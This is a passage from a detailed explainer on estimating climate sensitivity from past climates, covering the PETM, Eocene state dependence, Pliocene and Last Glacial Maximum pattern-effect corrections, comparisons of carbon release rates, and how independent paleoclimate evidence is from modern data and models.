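If a doubling of carbon dioxide still adds 4.0 W/m², an ECS of 6.5 °C means that λ is about −0.6 W/m² per degree, half the −1.3 that Sherwood and colleagues estimated for today's climate. With Eocene geography, the model has a sensitivity of 6.6 °C at three times the preindustrial level of carbon dioxide and 9.7 °C at six times. The assimilation compared only temperatures with the proxies, so it did not use those sensitivities. Agreement between the model and the proxies on the total warming doesn't prove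 that clouds caused the warming, because no proxy records ancient clouds.

Anagnostou, John and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy evidence for state-dependence of climate sensitivity in the Eocene greenhouse*, tested the idea over a much longer period. They used boron isotopes to reconstruct carbon dioxide through the entire Eocene, which began with the PETM and ended about 34 million years ago. Carbon dioxide averaged about 1,470 ppm in the warm interval between 53 and 49 million years ago and fell below 700 ppm by the end of the Eocene. To estimate global temperature, they used a climate model to scale up a record from one site in the equatorial Atlantic. They subtracted 0.5–1.5 °C for differences in the Sun and the continents and another 1.5 °C for the absence of ice sheets, then divided the remainder by the forcing from carbon dioxide.

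Sensitivity was highest in the warmest intervals and declined as the planet cooled. The estimates varied with the corrections used, but every version of the calculation showed the decline, and a separate temperature record based on oxygen isotopes showed a similar pattern. However, the continents were also moving, and ice sheets eventually grew. Anagnostou and colleagues say that the model with strong cloud feedbacks doesn't adequately describe the cooling after 39 million years ago, so something other than clouds and carbon dioxide was probably affecting the climate by then. They also didn't correct for other greenhouse gases. If methane was more plentiful in warm periods, sensitivity could appear to depend on the state of the climate even if it didn't.

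Evidence from colder climates is mixed. *The Impact of a Stochastic Parameterization Scheme on Climate Sensitivity in EC‐Earth* cites an analysis by Friedrich and colleagues (2016) that found warming of 1.78 °C per doubling of carbon dioxide in glacial periods and 4.88 °C in the warm periods between them. Part of that difference may come from intervals when ice sheets were growing quickly and temperature did not track carbon dioxide. Without those intervals, sensitivity depends less on how warm the climate is.

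For *No apparent state-dependency of equilibrium climate sensitivity*, Da and colleagues (2025) measured carbon isotopes in carbonate from ancient soils at two places on the Chinese Loess Plateau, where wind-blown dust has built up in layers through many ice ages. They used these measurements to calculate atmospheric carbon dioxide during the cold periods. Da's summary of the work describes climate sensitivity as relatively stable as the climate moved between glacial and interglacial states. Soil carbonates are among the less consistent proxies for carbon dioxide, although the team developed new limits on the values used in the calculation.

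This result is consistent with the Eocene evidence. The ice ages and the warm periods between them span only about 5 °C, with CO2 at or below 300 ppm, while the cloud effect becomes strong at several times that level. Climate sensitivity could be nearly constant across this cold range and increase in much warmer climates.

State dependence also complicates the evidence from the LGM and the Pliocene against high climate sensitivities, as *The radiative feedback continuum from Snowball Earth to an ice-free hothouse* (2024) notes. Correcting for it has to rely largely on models.

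The 6.5 °C is therefore not a reliable estimate of present sensitivity. The climate just before the PETM was already about 14 °C warmer than the preindustrial climate, and Tierney and colleagues conclude that sensitivity then was very likely higher than it is now or will be in the near future. The event does show that a large release of carbon can warm an almost ice-free planet by 5 °C or more. It also counts against a very low sensitivity today, though not as strongly as it might seem, because sensitivity could be low now and rise later. The averages from Inglis and colleagues are better evidence on this point because they include the cooler part of the range, and the lower ends of their 66% ranges are still between 1.8 and 2.4 °C.

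The PETM is more relevant to very high emissions. If clouds thin as the planet warms, each doubling of carbon dioxide would cause more warming than the last, and a sensitivity measured in today's climate would underestimate the total warming. Neither the PETM nor the Eocene record shows how much the planet would have to warm before this effect became important.

### How fast the carbon entered

The PETM is the fastest known large carbon release of the past 66 million years, but its speed is hard to measure. Sea-floor mud builds up so slowly that a few centimetres can cover thousands of years, and burrowing animals mix it. Wright and Schaller (2013) assumed that each layer in a New Jersey core was one year's sediment, and argued that the carbon isotope shift took only 13 years. *Onset of carbon isotope excursion at the Paleocene-Eocene thermal maximum took millennia* (2014) countered that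 this was impossible given how the carbon cycle and climate work, and that the same isotope records imply at least several thousand years.

*Anthropogenic carbon release rate unprecedented during the past 66 million years* (Zeebe, Ridgwell and Zachos, 2016) puts an upper limit on how fast the carbon was released without dating the layers. Carbon isotopes in the ocean respond to a release almost at once, but temperature lags because the ocean takes time to warm. A fast release would leave a visible gap in a core between the shift in carbon isotopes and the shift in oxygen isotopes, which record temperature. A core from Millville, New Jersey, has isotope measurements about every 0.23 cm through the onset, which spans 24.8 cm. Zeebe and colleagues found no lag of more than two measurements between the two shifts.

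If the release took 2,000 years, the 24.8 cm would represent that time, and successive measurements would be about 38 years apart. In the team's climate model, releasing 3,000 billion tonnes of carbon over 2,000 years makes temperature lag by about 135 years, which would have been easy to see. The lag is short enough to go unnoticed only if the release took at least 4,000 years. With 2,500–4,500 billion tonnes released in that initial phase, the average rate was at most 0.6 to 1.1 billion tonnes a year. People released about 10 billion tonnes in 2014, 9 to 16 times that rate.

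The core cannot resolve bursts shorter than about 40 years, but large ones would have left sudden steps in the carbon isotopes, and there are none. The result also depends heavily on a single core. Another method, which compared the size of the isotope shift in different parts of the carbon cycle, put the onset at under 3,000 years. Even if the first 4,100 billion tonnes in Harper and colleagues' scenario had entered in only 1,000 years, the rate would have been 4.1 billion tonnes a year, less than half of today's. Gutjahr and colleagues found a much larger total but a peak rate of only 0.58 billion tonnes a year, because they spread the release over about 50,000 years.

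The difference in speed matters most for ocean life. A slow release gives sea-floor carbonate and weathering time to neutralise much of the acid, so the same mass of carbon released at today's faster rate would acidify the surface ocean more severely. Zeebe and colleagues expect future extinctions to substantially exceed those of the PETM. They also describe the present as a state with no analogue, though this depends on how one compares rates over such different lengths of time. The slow release is an advantage for estimating sensitivity, however, because the warm phase lasted long enough for ocean temperatures to adjust, so ΔN was close to zero.

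## When a past climate is a fair guide to the present one

No past climate was identical to today's. Greenland and West Antarctica had less ice in the Pliocene. Just before the PETM, the planet was already about 14 °C warmer than in preindustrial times, and at the Last Glacial Maximum (LGM) an ice sheet covered much of North America. Anyone who estimates climate sensitivity from these periods assumes that such differences either don't matter much or can be corrected for.

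### The inference

The argument from a past climate to the present one has three premises:

1. The past climate changed by a known amount in response to a known forcing.
2. The processes that determined the size of that response work in much the same way today.
3. Any remaining differences are small, or researchers can correct for them.

If all three are true, the past climate gives a value of the feedback parameter that also applies today, after a correction:

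ECS = −ΔF(doubling) ÷ (λ(past) + Δλ)

The correction Δλ is the feedback parameter for a modern doubling of carbon dioxide minus the one for the past climate. An analyst who leaves it out assumes it is zero.

The disputes over carbon dioxide proxies, ice-age dust and the mass of carbon released in the PETM are mostly about how well we know past forcing and temperature. But even a perfectly measured past climate would be a misleading guide to the present if 1 W/m² of forcing had a different effect then.

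Whether a past climate is a fair guide to the present one depends on how the two are alike. Oldeman, Burton and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for assessing paleoclimate analogy*, distinguish resemblance in forcing (such as the level of carbon dioxide), in response (such as temperature) and in processes (such as tipping behaviour). A period can match today's climate closely in one of these and poorly in another. *Lessons from a high-CO2 world* (2020) examined a single warm interval of the Pliocene, about 3.2 million years ago, because Earth's orbit and continents were almost the same then as now and carbon dioxide was close to today's level. This interval is therefore a better match in forcing than the warm interval before the last ice age, when stronger summer sunlight in the north caused most of the warming. But a match in forcing doesn't show whether the Pliocene's clouds and oceans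 amplified warming as much as today's will.

### Why it matters where the warming happens

Because of the pattern effect, recent thermometer readings are a weak guide to whether climate sensitivity is high. The effect, which works mainly through low clouds, also influenced ancient climates.

In the western tropical Pacific, the warmest part of the open ocean, moist air rises and spreads out. Warming there heats the upper air over a wide area, so the planet loses the extra heat to space efficiently. The warm upper air also acts as a lid over cooler parts of the ocean, where low cloud forms beneath it and reflects sunlight. If most of the warming is in the Southern Ocean or the North Atlantic, the upper air warms less than the surface does. The lid weakens, low cloud thins, and the sea absorbs more sunlight. Two climates with the same average warming can therefore have quite different values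 of λ.

Cooper, Armour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates* that the western Pacific has warmed more than the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean over the past century. This pattern has made the climate look less sensitive than it will probably turn out to be. The pattern of warming in the Pliocene had the opposite effect.

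Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so its forcing is fairly even around the globe. The Pliocene also had forcings that varied by region, because Greenland and West Antarctica had less ice than today, forest grew further north, and some coastlines and sea passages were different. Climate models that include these changes show extra warming in two regions. Around Antarctica, the smaller ice sheet and lower land altered ocean circulation and warmed the Southern Ocean. In the North Atlantic, closed passages to the Arctic changed the Atlantic overturning circulation, and the loss of ice and the spread of vegetation added to the warming.

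Climate models of the Pliocene usually have the Bering Strait closed, but geological evidence suggests that it had begun to open before then. Proxy measurements also show a warm North Atlantic, so the evidence for that warmth doesn't depend on the strait being closed, although the explanation for it might.

### Correcting the Pliocene estimate

For years, researchers estimated that the Pliocene's warm interval was about 3 °C warmer than preindustrial times. In *Pliocene Warmth and Patterns of Climate Change* (2025), Tierney and colleagues combined sea-surface proxies with climate simulations through data assimilation and estimated 4.1 °C (95% range 3.0–5.3 °C). More warming from the same carbon dioxide implies a more sensitive climate. In January 2026, Cooper, Armour and colleagues examined how much of that extra sensitivity applies to the present in *Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain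 climate sensitivity and 21st-century warming*.

They began with the energy budget. Carbon dioxide at 375 ppm, against 284 before industry, gives a forcing of 1.6 W/m², and methane and nitrous oxide bring this to about 2.2. For everything else (ice sheets, vegetation, and the shape of the land and coasts) they used an estimate of 1.7 W/m² from Dvorak, Armour and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Pliocene climate forcing, sea-surface temperature patterns*. The total is 3.9 W/m². With the planet close to equilibrium:

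λ = −3.9/4.1 ≈ −1.0 W/m² per °C

ECS without a correction = 4.0/1.0 = 4.0 °C

To find the correction, the team ran five atmosphere models that take sea surface temperature as an input. Each model ran for about 30 years with the preindustrial ocean, then again with a map of the Pliocene ocean, and again with the ocean that other simulations project long after a doubling of carbon dioxide. The models kept greenhouse gases and ice sheets as they are today in every run. Only the sea surface and sea ice differed between the runs, so ΔF was zero and λ was the change in the energy balance divided by the change in temperature.

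The runs with one of the models, CAM5, show how this works. With the Pliocene ocean, the air was 3.98 °C warmer than in the preindustrial run and the planet lost an extra 1.90 W/m². With the ocean for doubled carbon dioxide, it was 3.21 °C warmer and lost an extra 3.07 W/m². So:

λ (Pliocene) = −1.90/3.98 = −0.48

λ (doubled carbon dioxide) = −3.07/3.21 = −0.96

Δλ = −0.96 − (−0.48) = −0.48

In this model, the planet shed half as much heat per degree of warming when the warming followed the Pliocene pattern. Most of the difference came from low clouds outside the tropics, especially over the North Atlantic and the Indian Ocean sector of the Southern Ocean.

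Cooper and colleagues tested three Pliocene maps in all five models and several more maps in two of them, 23 runs in total. They settled on a correction of −0.37 ± 0.32 W/m² per degree (one standard deviation). The simple calculation then becomes:

ECS = 4.0/(1.0 + 0.37) = 2.9 °C

Their full calculation, which allows for errors in every input, moves the most likely value from 3.7 to 2.7 °C.

The models supply only the difference between the two patterns. Their values of λ for the Pliocene average about −0.65, well short of the −1.0 from the energy budget, so they would be a poor source for the absolute value. Taking the difference removes any error that is the same in both runs, but not an error that affects one region's clouds more than another's.

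The correction also changes the explanation of the Pliocene's warmth. If λ is −1.37 for greenhouse gases, their 2.2 W/m² of forcing would have caused about 1.6 °C of warming. The other 2.5 °C would have come from only 1.7 W/m² of forcing by ice, land and vegetation, so each W/m² of that forcing would have caused about twice as much warming as each W/m² from greenhouse gases. Earlier modelling had attributed most of the Pliocene's warmth to carbon dioxide. Cooper and colleagues accept that their result means the other forcings contributed more than researchers had thought. The exact split in this rough calculation depends heavily on the size of the correction.

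### The correction for the ice age

The group had already applied the method to the LGM, using the same five atmosphere models and four reconstructions of the ice-age ocean. The reconstructions differ in the tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean, but all four show especially strong cooling in the North Pacific and North Atlantic, peaking near 40° N. In models, ice sheets produce this pattern because a bright mass of ice several kilometres high bends the prevailing winds and chills the oceans beside it. Low cloud then increases over the colder water and reflects more sunlight, which amplifies the cooling.

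Cooper and colleagues estimated the ice-age correction at −0.37 ± 0.23 W/m² per degree. It matches the Pliocene figure partly because the two happen to round to the same number and partly because they come from the same models.

For the LGM, the correction replaced another one with the opposite sign. Sherwood and colleagues had assumed that a colder climate is less sensitive, a form of state dependence, so they moved the ice-age λ closer to zero to make it fit the present. For 6 °C of cooling, the adjustment was +0.3 W/m² per degree. The total forcing of −8.43 W/m² gives an uncorrected λ of −1.4, and the two adjustments lead to very different answers:

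ECS with the old adjustment = 4.0/(1.4 − 0.3) = 3.6 °C

ECS with the new correction = 4.0/(1.4 + 0.37) = 2.3 °C

In the full calculation, the most likely value from the LGM alone fell by 1.3 °C, to 2.0 °C.

To test whether both effects could be real, the team shrank each temperature map until its average change was only half a degree, keeping its shape. With so little cooling, the planet's average temperature can hardly affect the feedbacks, so any remaining difference must come from the pattern. The pattern effect was larger than the total correction. A colder planet seemed somewhat less sensitive, as Sherwood and colleagues had assumed, but this temperature effect offset only part of the pattern effect, and its size varied from model to model.

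The one exception to this result was in CAM5, where one group of maps from the edge of a reconstruction's error range gave a positive correction. In most of those maps, large parts of the Southern Ocean were warmer during the ice age than in preindustrial times. Shell chemistry, deep-ocean temperatures and signs of more Antarctic sea ice all make that warmth unlikely.

### How well the Pliocene correction holds up

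The sign of the correction is better established than its size. All 15 combinations of the five models with the three main Pliocene maps gave a negative value, but the values ranged from −0.02 to −0.69. Supplementary tables from Cooper and colleagues show that the choice of map made a large difference. The last column applies each map's average correction to a λ of −1.0.

| Map of the Pliocene ocean | Average Δλ in five models | ECS |
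|---|---|---|
| Main reconstruction by Tierney and colleagues | −0.48 | 2.7 °C |
| Separate reconstruction by Annan and colleagues | −0.29 | 3.1 °C |
| Tierney and colleagues' method, starting only from standard Pliocene simulations | −0.12 | 3.6 °C |

The first and last maps use the same method and proxies but start the data assimilation from different simulations. When the team started instead from simulations with altered cloud physics, designed to reproduce the Pliocene's temperature contrasts, the correction was about −0.6 in the two models used to test it. Because the correction varies from −0.12 to −0.6 depending on the starting simulations, measurements don't yet constrain it well. Using the most extreme maps in the reconstruction's error range widened the spread to between −1.01 and +0.13.

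More measurements from the Southern Ocean would help most. All the reconstructions show extra warming there, but Cooper and colleagues say sparse data leave its strength uncertain and that this uncertainty accounts for much of the spread in the correction. *Lessons from a high-CO2 world* had only 32 sites for the entire ocean.

Carbon dioxide alone may also cause a similar pattern, given enough time. In *Connecting warming patterns of the paleo-ocean to our future*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) worked out how sea-surface temperatures have varied together over the past 10 million years. They compared 17 ocean sites with the western Pacific, according to Eos' *Paleoclimate patterns offer hints about future warming*. The ancient pattern resembled simulations of the ocean thousands of years after a quadrupling of carbon dioxide, with strong warming in the North Pacific, the North Atlantic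 and the Southern Ocean. If carbon dioxide alone eventually warms these regions so strongly, it caused part of the warming attributed to Pliocene ice sheets, and the correction for ice sheets is too large.

Cooper and colleagues can partly answer this, because their comparison already uses simulations of the distant future, in which the Southern Ocean has had many centuries to warm. They also point out that the LGM reconstructions show no special amplification in the Southern Ocean, although carbon dioxide was low for thousands of years. If a slow response to carbon dioxide were the main cause, the amplification should appear in the cold climate as well as the warm one. Ice sheets and sea passages also changed along with carbon dioxide over the past 10 million years, so evidence from that period can't cleanly isolate the effect of carbon dioxide. But the simulated Southern Ocean is still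 warming when the long runs end, and the team says that separating the two causes will take more work.

The calculation also assumes 375 ppm of carbon dioxide, which the 2026 ice-core measurements have made less secure. The correction itself comes from comparing temperature maps, so it doesn't depend directly on the carbon dioxide level. The λ to which researchers add it does. The table repeats the simple calculation for different levels, with everything else unchanged. (It uses unrounded values of λ, so the results for 375 ppm are slightly higher than those above.)

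| Carbon dioxide | Total forcing | ECS without correction | ECS with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 ppm | 2.1 W/m² | 7.7 °C | 4.5 °C |
| 350 ppm | 3.4 W/m² | 4.8 °C | 3.3 °C |
| 375 ppm | 3.9 W/m² | 4.2 °C | 3.0 °C |
| 400 ppm | 4.5 W/m² | 3.7 °C | 2.7 °C |

At 300 ppm, the correction would still remove much of the apparent sensitivity, but the remaining 4.5 °C would be a sign that some other forcing is missing from the budget.

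Even at 375 ppm, the Pliocene evidence alone leaves a wide range of possible sensitivities. If every sensitivity up to 20 °C is assumed equally likely beforehand, the corrected evidence gives a median of 3.8 °C and a 66% range of 2.4–7.2 °C, compared with 4.7 °C and 3.2–7.4 °C without the correction. The top of the range barely falls, and the 95th percentile rises from 11.2 to 12.9 °C, because the correction is itself uncertain. If the total forcing was 2.7 W/m², one standard deviation below the central value, and the true correction was close to zero, the sensitivity would be about 6 °C. The Pliocene evidence tightens the upper limit only when combined with other evidence.

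The correction is also valid only while the ice sheets last. Cooper and colleagues assume in their projections that the ice sheets survive this century. They warn that losing the West Antarctic ice sheet could shift the pattern of warming and, over a longer time, set off amplifying feedbacks like those of the Pliocene. The uncorrected figure may be more relevant for the next few centuries or millennia.

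### Thresholds, and the limits of the record

Geologists usually reason from the present to the past. They watch a river lay down mud, for example, and then recognise the same layers in old rock. Scientists who use paleoclimate analogues reason from the past to the present, and the philosopher Aja Watkins has examined when this is legitimate. In *Is Contemporary Climate Change Really Unprecedented?*, she accepts that nothing exactly like the present has happened before. But Earth's history is long and its climate has changed many times, so it would be surprising if nothing had been similar in the ways that matter for a particular prediction.

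An ancient climate can be treated as a natural, full-sized model. It includes every process that affects the climate, even those that scientists haven't discovered, which no computer model does. But nobody can rerun it under different conditions, whereas a modeller can remove the Pliocene's ice sheets from a simulation to see what changes, as Dvorak and colleagues in effect did. Correcting for the pattern effect therefore requires both the ancient climate, which supplies the total response, and computer models, which divide that response among its causes.

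One philosophical defence of analogues concerns thresholds. Modellers tune and check climate models against observations from roughly the past two centuries. If parts of the climate are about to cross a threshold and behave in ways not seen in that period, a good match with the observations is weak evidence that a model will get the new behaviour right. For instance, no large ice sheet has been lost during the thermometer record, so the record can't show how clouds over the Southern Ocean respond to such a loss. The Pliocene can at least give an indication. On this view, a past period doesn't have to resemble the present overall to be useful. Modellers can use different periods to test different processes, provided that they choose each period for the feature they want to test.

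This is a good reason to study a period even when it gives a poor overall estimate of sensitivity. The PETM is too hot to determine the present value of ECS but remains the best test of how models simulate clouds in a very warm world. A weakness of this defence is that choosing a suitable period requires knowing which of its features affect the process in question, and much of that knowledge comes from the models. For example, the Pliocene had roughly modern carbon dioxide and continents, and it looked like a closer match to the present than it was until researchers simulated the effects of ice and topography separately.

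Adrian Currie, another philosopher, is more concerned with the quality of the record. Currie's talk abstract, *Paleo-Climate & Future-Climate*, separates two uses of the record. Researchers can draw on a past climate because some of its features match those expected in future. They can also test whether a simulation reproduces the distant past. If it does, they have some reason to think that it captures how the climate works and not just how it has behaved lately. That would justify using the simulation for conditions unlike any on record.

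Currie sees three obstacles to using past climates as a guide to the present one. The data are patchy, so scientists need a good deal of theory to turn them into a picture of the past, and a different theory might give a different picture. There is also an enormous amount of data, so people can find patterns that mean nothing. Finally, the climate may be what Currie calls historical, meaning that small differences in its starting point or path lead to very different outcomes. If so, the past could be a poor guide even with perfect data.

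The remedy for the first two obstacles is to keep the theory used to read the proxies separate from the theory in the simulations. A boron measurement in a shell, for example, relies on chemistry that has nothing to do with how a model represents clouds. The Pliocene maps don't fully meet this standard because they start from climate simulations, and the size of the correction depends on which simulations are used. But the proxies do change the maps, adding more warming in the North Atlantic and Southern Ocean than the models produce on their own. Currie thinks that when the theories aren't separate, scientists can still weigh the loss of independence against what they gain from using the extra theory.

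Currie treats the third obstacle as a hypothesis that researchers can test, and one that may be true of some features of the climate and false of others. Ocean currents might depend strongly on the path the climate has taken while global temperature does not. There is modest evidence that global temperature is the steadier of the two. The LGM and the Pliocene were on opposite sides of the preindustrial climate and came about in different ways. After correction, their most likely sensitivities are 2.0 and 2.7 °C, which is a small difference given the errors. (Both corrections come from the same atmosphere models, so the agreement is less impressive than it would otherwise be.)

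### Whether today's rate of change rules out a comparison

Scientists often say that the climate is changing faster now than at almost any time in the geological past. This is a useful reply to the argument that the climate has always changed. It is also a problem for anyone who uses past climates to predict the future, because the past is a poorer guide if nothing like the present has happened before.

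Watkins questions the comparison of rates behind the claim. People measure present changes every year or more often, while one sample of ancient mud may cover thousands of years. For anything that rises and falls, the measured rate depends on the time span of the measurement. She compares this to measuring the coast of Britain, where a shorter ruler gives a longer result because it follows more of the bays and headlands.

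Suppose that an ancient episode released 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon in a single century, at 10 billion tonnes a year, which is about the present rate of human emissions. For the next 3,900 years it released nothing. A geologist who could see only part of this detail would calculate these average rates:

| Interval measured from the start | Carbon released (billion tonnes) | Average rate (billion tonnes a year) |
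|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1,000 | 10 |
| 500 years | 1,000 | 2 |
| 1,000 years | 1,000 | 1 |
| 4,000 years | 1,000 | 0.25 |

With samples 4,000 years apart, the episode would seem 40 times slower than present-day change, although for a century it was just as fast. Most real processes have many bursts and pauses of different lengths, and some reverse, so the measured rate still falls as the time between samples grows, but less steeply than in this example. A compilation of 194 temperature changes over the past 476 million years shows the same relationship between measured rate and time span.

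The remedy is temporal scaling. A researcher calculates the rate over many intervals and plots each rate against the length of its interval, with both on logarithmic scales. The points usually lie near a straight, downward-sloping line, which the researcher can extend to estimate the rate over a shorter or longer interval. The researcher can then compare two episodes over the same length of time.

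The palaeontologist Philip Gingerich did this for the PETM in 2019. Watkins reports that the line for the PETM slopes downward, while the line for modern emissions is almost flat because emissions have so far only risen. In Gingerich's data, the two lines cross at about 178 years. The modern rate of carbon release is higher than the PETM rate over longer intervals and lower over shorter ones.

Watkins proposes three limits on the interval used to compare rates. First, a line extended beyond the actual measurements becomes less certain the further it goes, and at some point it is no longer worth trusting. Second, the interval should be no longer than the shorter of the two events. Third, it should suit the purpose, so someone predicting the next 100 to 500 years should compare rates over 100 to 500 years. She doubts that a process of this kind has a single true rate, just as a coast may have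 no single true length.

This is a sound objection to comparing a yearly rate with an average over thousands of years, but it doesn't show that the PETM ever released carbon as fast as people do now. The 178 years comes from extending a trend line, and nobody has detected a burst of that length. To match the present rate over 178 years, the PETM would have had to release nearly 1,800 billion tonnes of carbon, more than half of the 3,000 billion tonnes that Zeebe and colleagues used for the whole initial release. If the mud in their New Jersey core built up steadily over 4,000 years, 178 years would cover about five successive measurements. A burst that large should then show up as a step in the carbon isotopes, and no such step appears. One core can't settle the question, but it is more direct evidence than an extended trend line. People are probably releasing carbon faster than the PETM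 did, even over a century or two.

For climate sensitivity, the rate of warming matters less than the size of the forcing, which mainly determines the eventual warming. The rate does affect how the warming unfolds. When warming is fast, the Southern Ocean lags behind, as it has over the past century, and the pattern effect temporarily holds temperatures down. A slow ancient warming can't show how long that delay will last.

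The rate of change matters far more for living things, because whether a species can adapt or move in time depends on how quickly its surroundings change. A biologist using the PETM to predict extinctions therefore needs to compare its rate with today's over the same number of years as the prediction covers. If the rates differ at that timescale, the biologist has to correct for the difference, and nobody has a correction for species comparable to the one climate scientists have worked out for clouds.

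## How far the paleoclimate evidence is independent of modern data and models

Paleoclimate evidence is partly independent of modern data and computer models. The ice ages happened regardless of how we measure or model the climate today, but published estimates of climate sensitivity from the past use some of both. People sometimes present old climates as a check on climate science that needs neither, which is wrong if taken literally. How independent the evidence is depends on what "independent" means.

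Paleoclimate evidence concerns entirely different events from modern climate data and comes mostly from different instruments, but its interpretation shares many theoretical assumptions with the rest of climate science. The cooling at the Last Glacial Maximum (LGM) had nothing to do with the warming since 1850, so uncertainty about factory smoke, or about the heat the ocean is now absorbing, doesn't affect the evidence from that period. A machine that measures boron in a shell also won't go wrong for the same reasons as a thermometer at an airport. But where the theoretical assumptions are shared, a mistake about clouds, for instance, could distort both results.

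In *Aggregating Evidence in Climate Science*, the philosopher Martin Vezér (2015) calls two lines of evidence "relevantly independent" if each supports the conclusion without relying on the same set of assumptions as the other. Annan and Hargreaves (2017), in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, give a statistical definition. Ice-age cooling and modern warming both depend on climate sensitivity, so they are bound to be related. They still count as independent evidence if learning one would not help someone who already knew the true sensitivity to predict the other.

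### What each step borrows

An abstract for a philosophy conference session, *Paleoclimate Proxy Data* (2022), calls paleoclimate data a "complex, model-laden data product". The table lists the steps from a sample to an estimate of climate sensitivity.

| Step | What researchers borrow | Use of climate models |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide from ice | Laboratory gas standards | None |
| Carbon dioxide from shells | Calibrations on living foraminifera, and an estimate of seawater alkalinity | Some |
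| Local temperature | Calibrations on living organisms and recent sediments | Little |
| Global temperature | Simulations that fill the gaps, or a ratio of tropical to global change | Heavy |
| Forcing from greenhouse gases | Laboratory measurements of how gases absorb radiation | Small adjustments |
| Forcing from ice sheets | Geological maps of the ice | Heavy |
| Forcing from dust and vegetation | Dust deposits and fossil pollen | Heavy |
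| Application to the present | Corrections for the pattern effect or state dependence | Heavy |

No observation measures climate sensitivity directly. Annan and Hargreaves point out that researchers always need a model to estimate it from observations, though the model may be as simple as one line of arithmetic. So "without models" can only mean without the large computer simulations of the atmosphere and ocean.

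The proxies depend on modern thermometers. To calibrate them, researchers compare shells or organic molecules from the top of the seabed with the temperature of the water above. The calibration takes from modern data only the relationship between chemistry and temperature, not the warming trend or how temperature responds to carbon dioxide. If thermometers had exaggerated the warming of the past century by 0.3 °C, the calibration would hardly change, because it covers seas from near freezing to almost 30 °C. The error would be much more serious if ancient algae had responded to temperature differently from living ones.

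Researchers also tend not to adjust one proxy to agree with another, or to merge proxies statistically. *Paleoclimate proxies and the benefits of disunity* defends this practice because it keeps the lines of evidence separate and avoids errors that nobody can identify or measure. Data assimilation loses some of this benefit.

Simpler estimates of global temperature also need an assumption about places with no measurements. For the Pliocene, Sherwood and colleagues started from a tropical warming of about 1.5 °C and doubled it. They did this because the temperature of tropical seas had changed about half as much as that of the whole planet over the past 500,000 years, and simulations of the Last Glacial Maximum gave a similar ratio. Nobody knows whether the ratio held in the warmer Pliocene.

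Geology shows roughly where the ice sheets were, but not how much sunlight they reflected through the clouds above them. Models have to calculate that from a map of the ice. Two rounds of an international model comparison used different maps, which changed the forcing by about 1 W/m².

The correction for the pattern effect relies the most on modern data and models. Three of the five atmosphere models that Cooper and colleagues used (CAM4, CAM5 and CAM6) are successive versions of one model. Annan and Hargreaves note that running a single model 30 times would give the same answer 30 times, whether the model was good or bad, and that even separate teams share code and methods. Agreement among the five is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among five unrelated models would be.

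### What survives with the least modelling

The most secure result is the estimate of greenhouse-gas forcing at the Last Glacial Maximum, about −3.1 W/m², which relies on little more than air trapped in ice and laboratory physics. The finding that the planet was at least 3 °C colder is also fairly secure, because Sherwood and colleagues report that low-latitude observations alone imply that much cooling.

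These results already give a rough upper limit on sensitivity. If greenhouse gases had caused all of a 5 °C cooling, the sensitivity would be:

4.0 × 5 ÷ 3.1 ≈ 6.4 °C per doubling of carbon dioxide

Ice sheets almost certainly caused some of the cooling, and dust and sparser vegetation probably did too, so the true figure should be lower. With 7 °C of cooling, the limit would be about 9 °C. This calculation uses hardly any climate modelling, but it assumes that feedbacks were about as strong then as they are now.

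Ruling out a low sensitivity takes more modelling, because it requires estimating how much of the cooling the ice, dust and vegetation caused. Adding those forcings lowers the estimate from 6.4 to 2.4 °C. If Sherwood and colleagues' errors for the cooling and the forcing are independent and normally distributed, the 66% range is about 1.8–3.2 °C and the 90% range about 1.4–4.2 °C. These ranges are much more useful than an upper limit of 6 to 9 °C, but most of the forcing used to calculate them comes from models.

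### Why partly shared evidence still counts

Suppose someone thinks climate sensitivity is equally likely to be above or below 2 °C. A piece of evidence favours "above" by 5 to 1 if it is five times as likely to be observed when sensitivity is above 2 °C as when it is below. By Bayes' theorem, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by that ratio, so this evidence moves the odds of "above" from even to 5 to 1.

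If a second line of evidence also favours "above" by 5 to 1, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, the odds become 25 to 1. But if two laboratories applied the same faulty calibration to the same shells, the second result would have matched the first whatever the true sensitivity was, so the odds stay at 5 to 1.

Most real cases are somewhere in between. For example, suppose each line of evidence has a 50% chance of favouring "above" if "above" is true, and a 10% chance if it is false. Suppose also that the second line has some chance of merely repeating the first.

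| Chance that the second line repeats the first | Combined odds | Probability of "above" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (errors independent) | 25 to 1 | 96% |
| 25% | 9.6 to 1 | 91% |
| 50% | 6.8 to 1 | 87% |
| 100% (errors wholly shared) | 5 to 1 | 83% |

A second line of evidence still helps when it is only partly independent of the first, but its value falls quickly as the dependence grows. If the hypothesis is false, two separate errors in its favour are unlikely. Even a modest chance that the second line repeats the first line's error therefore makes repetition the main explanation for their agreement.

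The same reasoning applies to measurements. Sherwood and colleagues give the example of a thermometer with an error of 2 °C. Averaging its reading with one from a different technology cuts the error to 1.4 °C, while reading the same thermometer twice doesn't reduce it at all. With a second thermometer from the same manufacturer, one would have to find out why the thermometers go wrong. (If half of the variance were shared, the error would be about 1.7 °C.)

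Shared errors can also cancel. Annan and Hargreaves ran a very simple climate model many times with different values for ocean heat uptake, modern aerosols, ice-age dust and ice sheets. With climate sensitivity fixed at 3.5 °C, the expected warming over the twentieth century was 0.85 ± 0.4 °C. Knowing a run's temperature at the Last Glacial Maximum did not improve that prediction.

They then assumed that ice-age dust and modern aerosols had the same forcing, which is crude but not absurd, since both affect clouds. Under that assumption, an unusually mild ice age meant that aerosol forcing was weak, so the twentieth century warmed more than expected. An analyst who assumed a typical aerosol effect would then underestimate sensitivity from the ice age and overestimate it from the twentieth century, and averaging the two estimates would remove part of the error. Sherwood and colleagues call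 such errors "buffered" and worry more about "reinforcing" errors, which push both estimates in the same direction.

Annan and Hargreaves accept that independence is partly a matter of judgement. A researcher who knows no way to predict one observation from another will treat the two as independent. This is reasonable, but it means that observations with an undiscovered shared error will also be treated as independent.

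The philosopher Vezér distinguishes the strength of a conclusion from its security. Agreement among unrelated lines of evidence makes a conclusion stronger, because the lines would be unlikely to agree if it were false. It also makes the conclusion more secure, because the remaining lines would still support it if one were lost.

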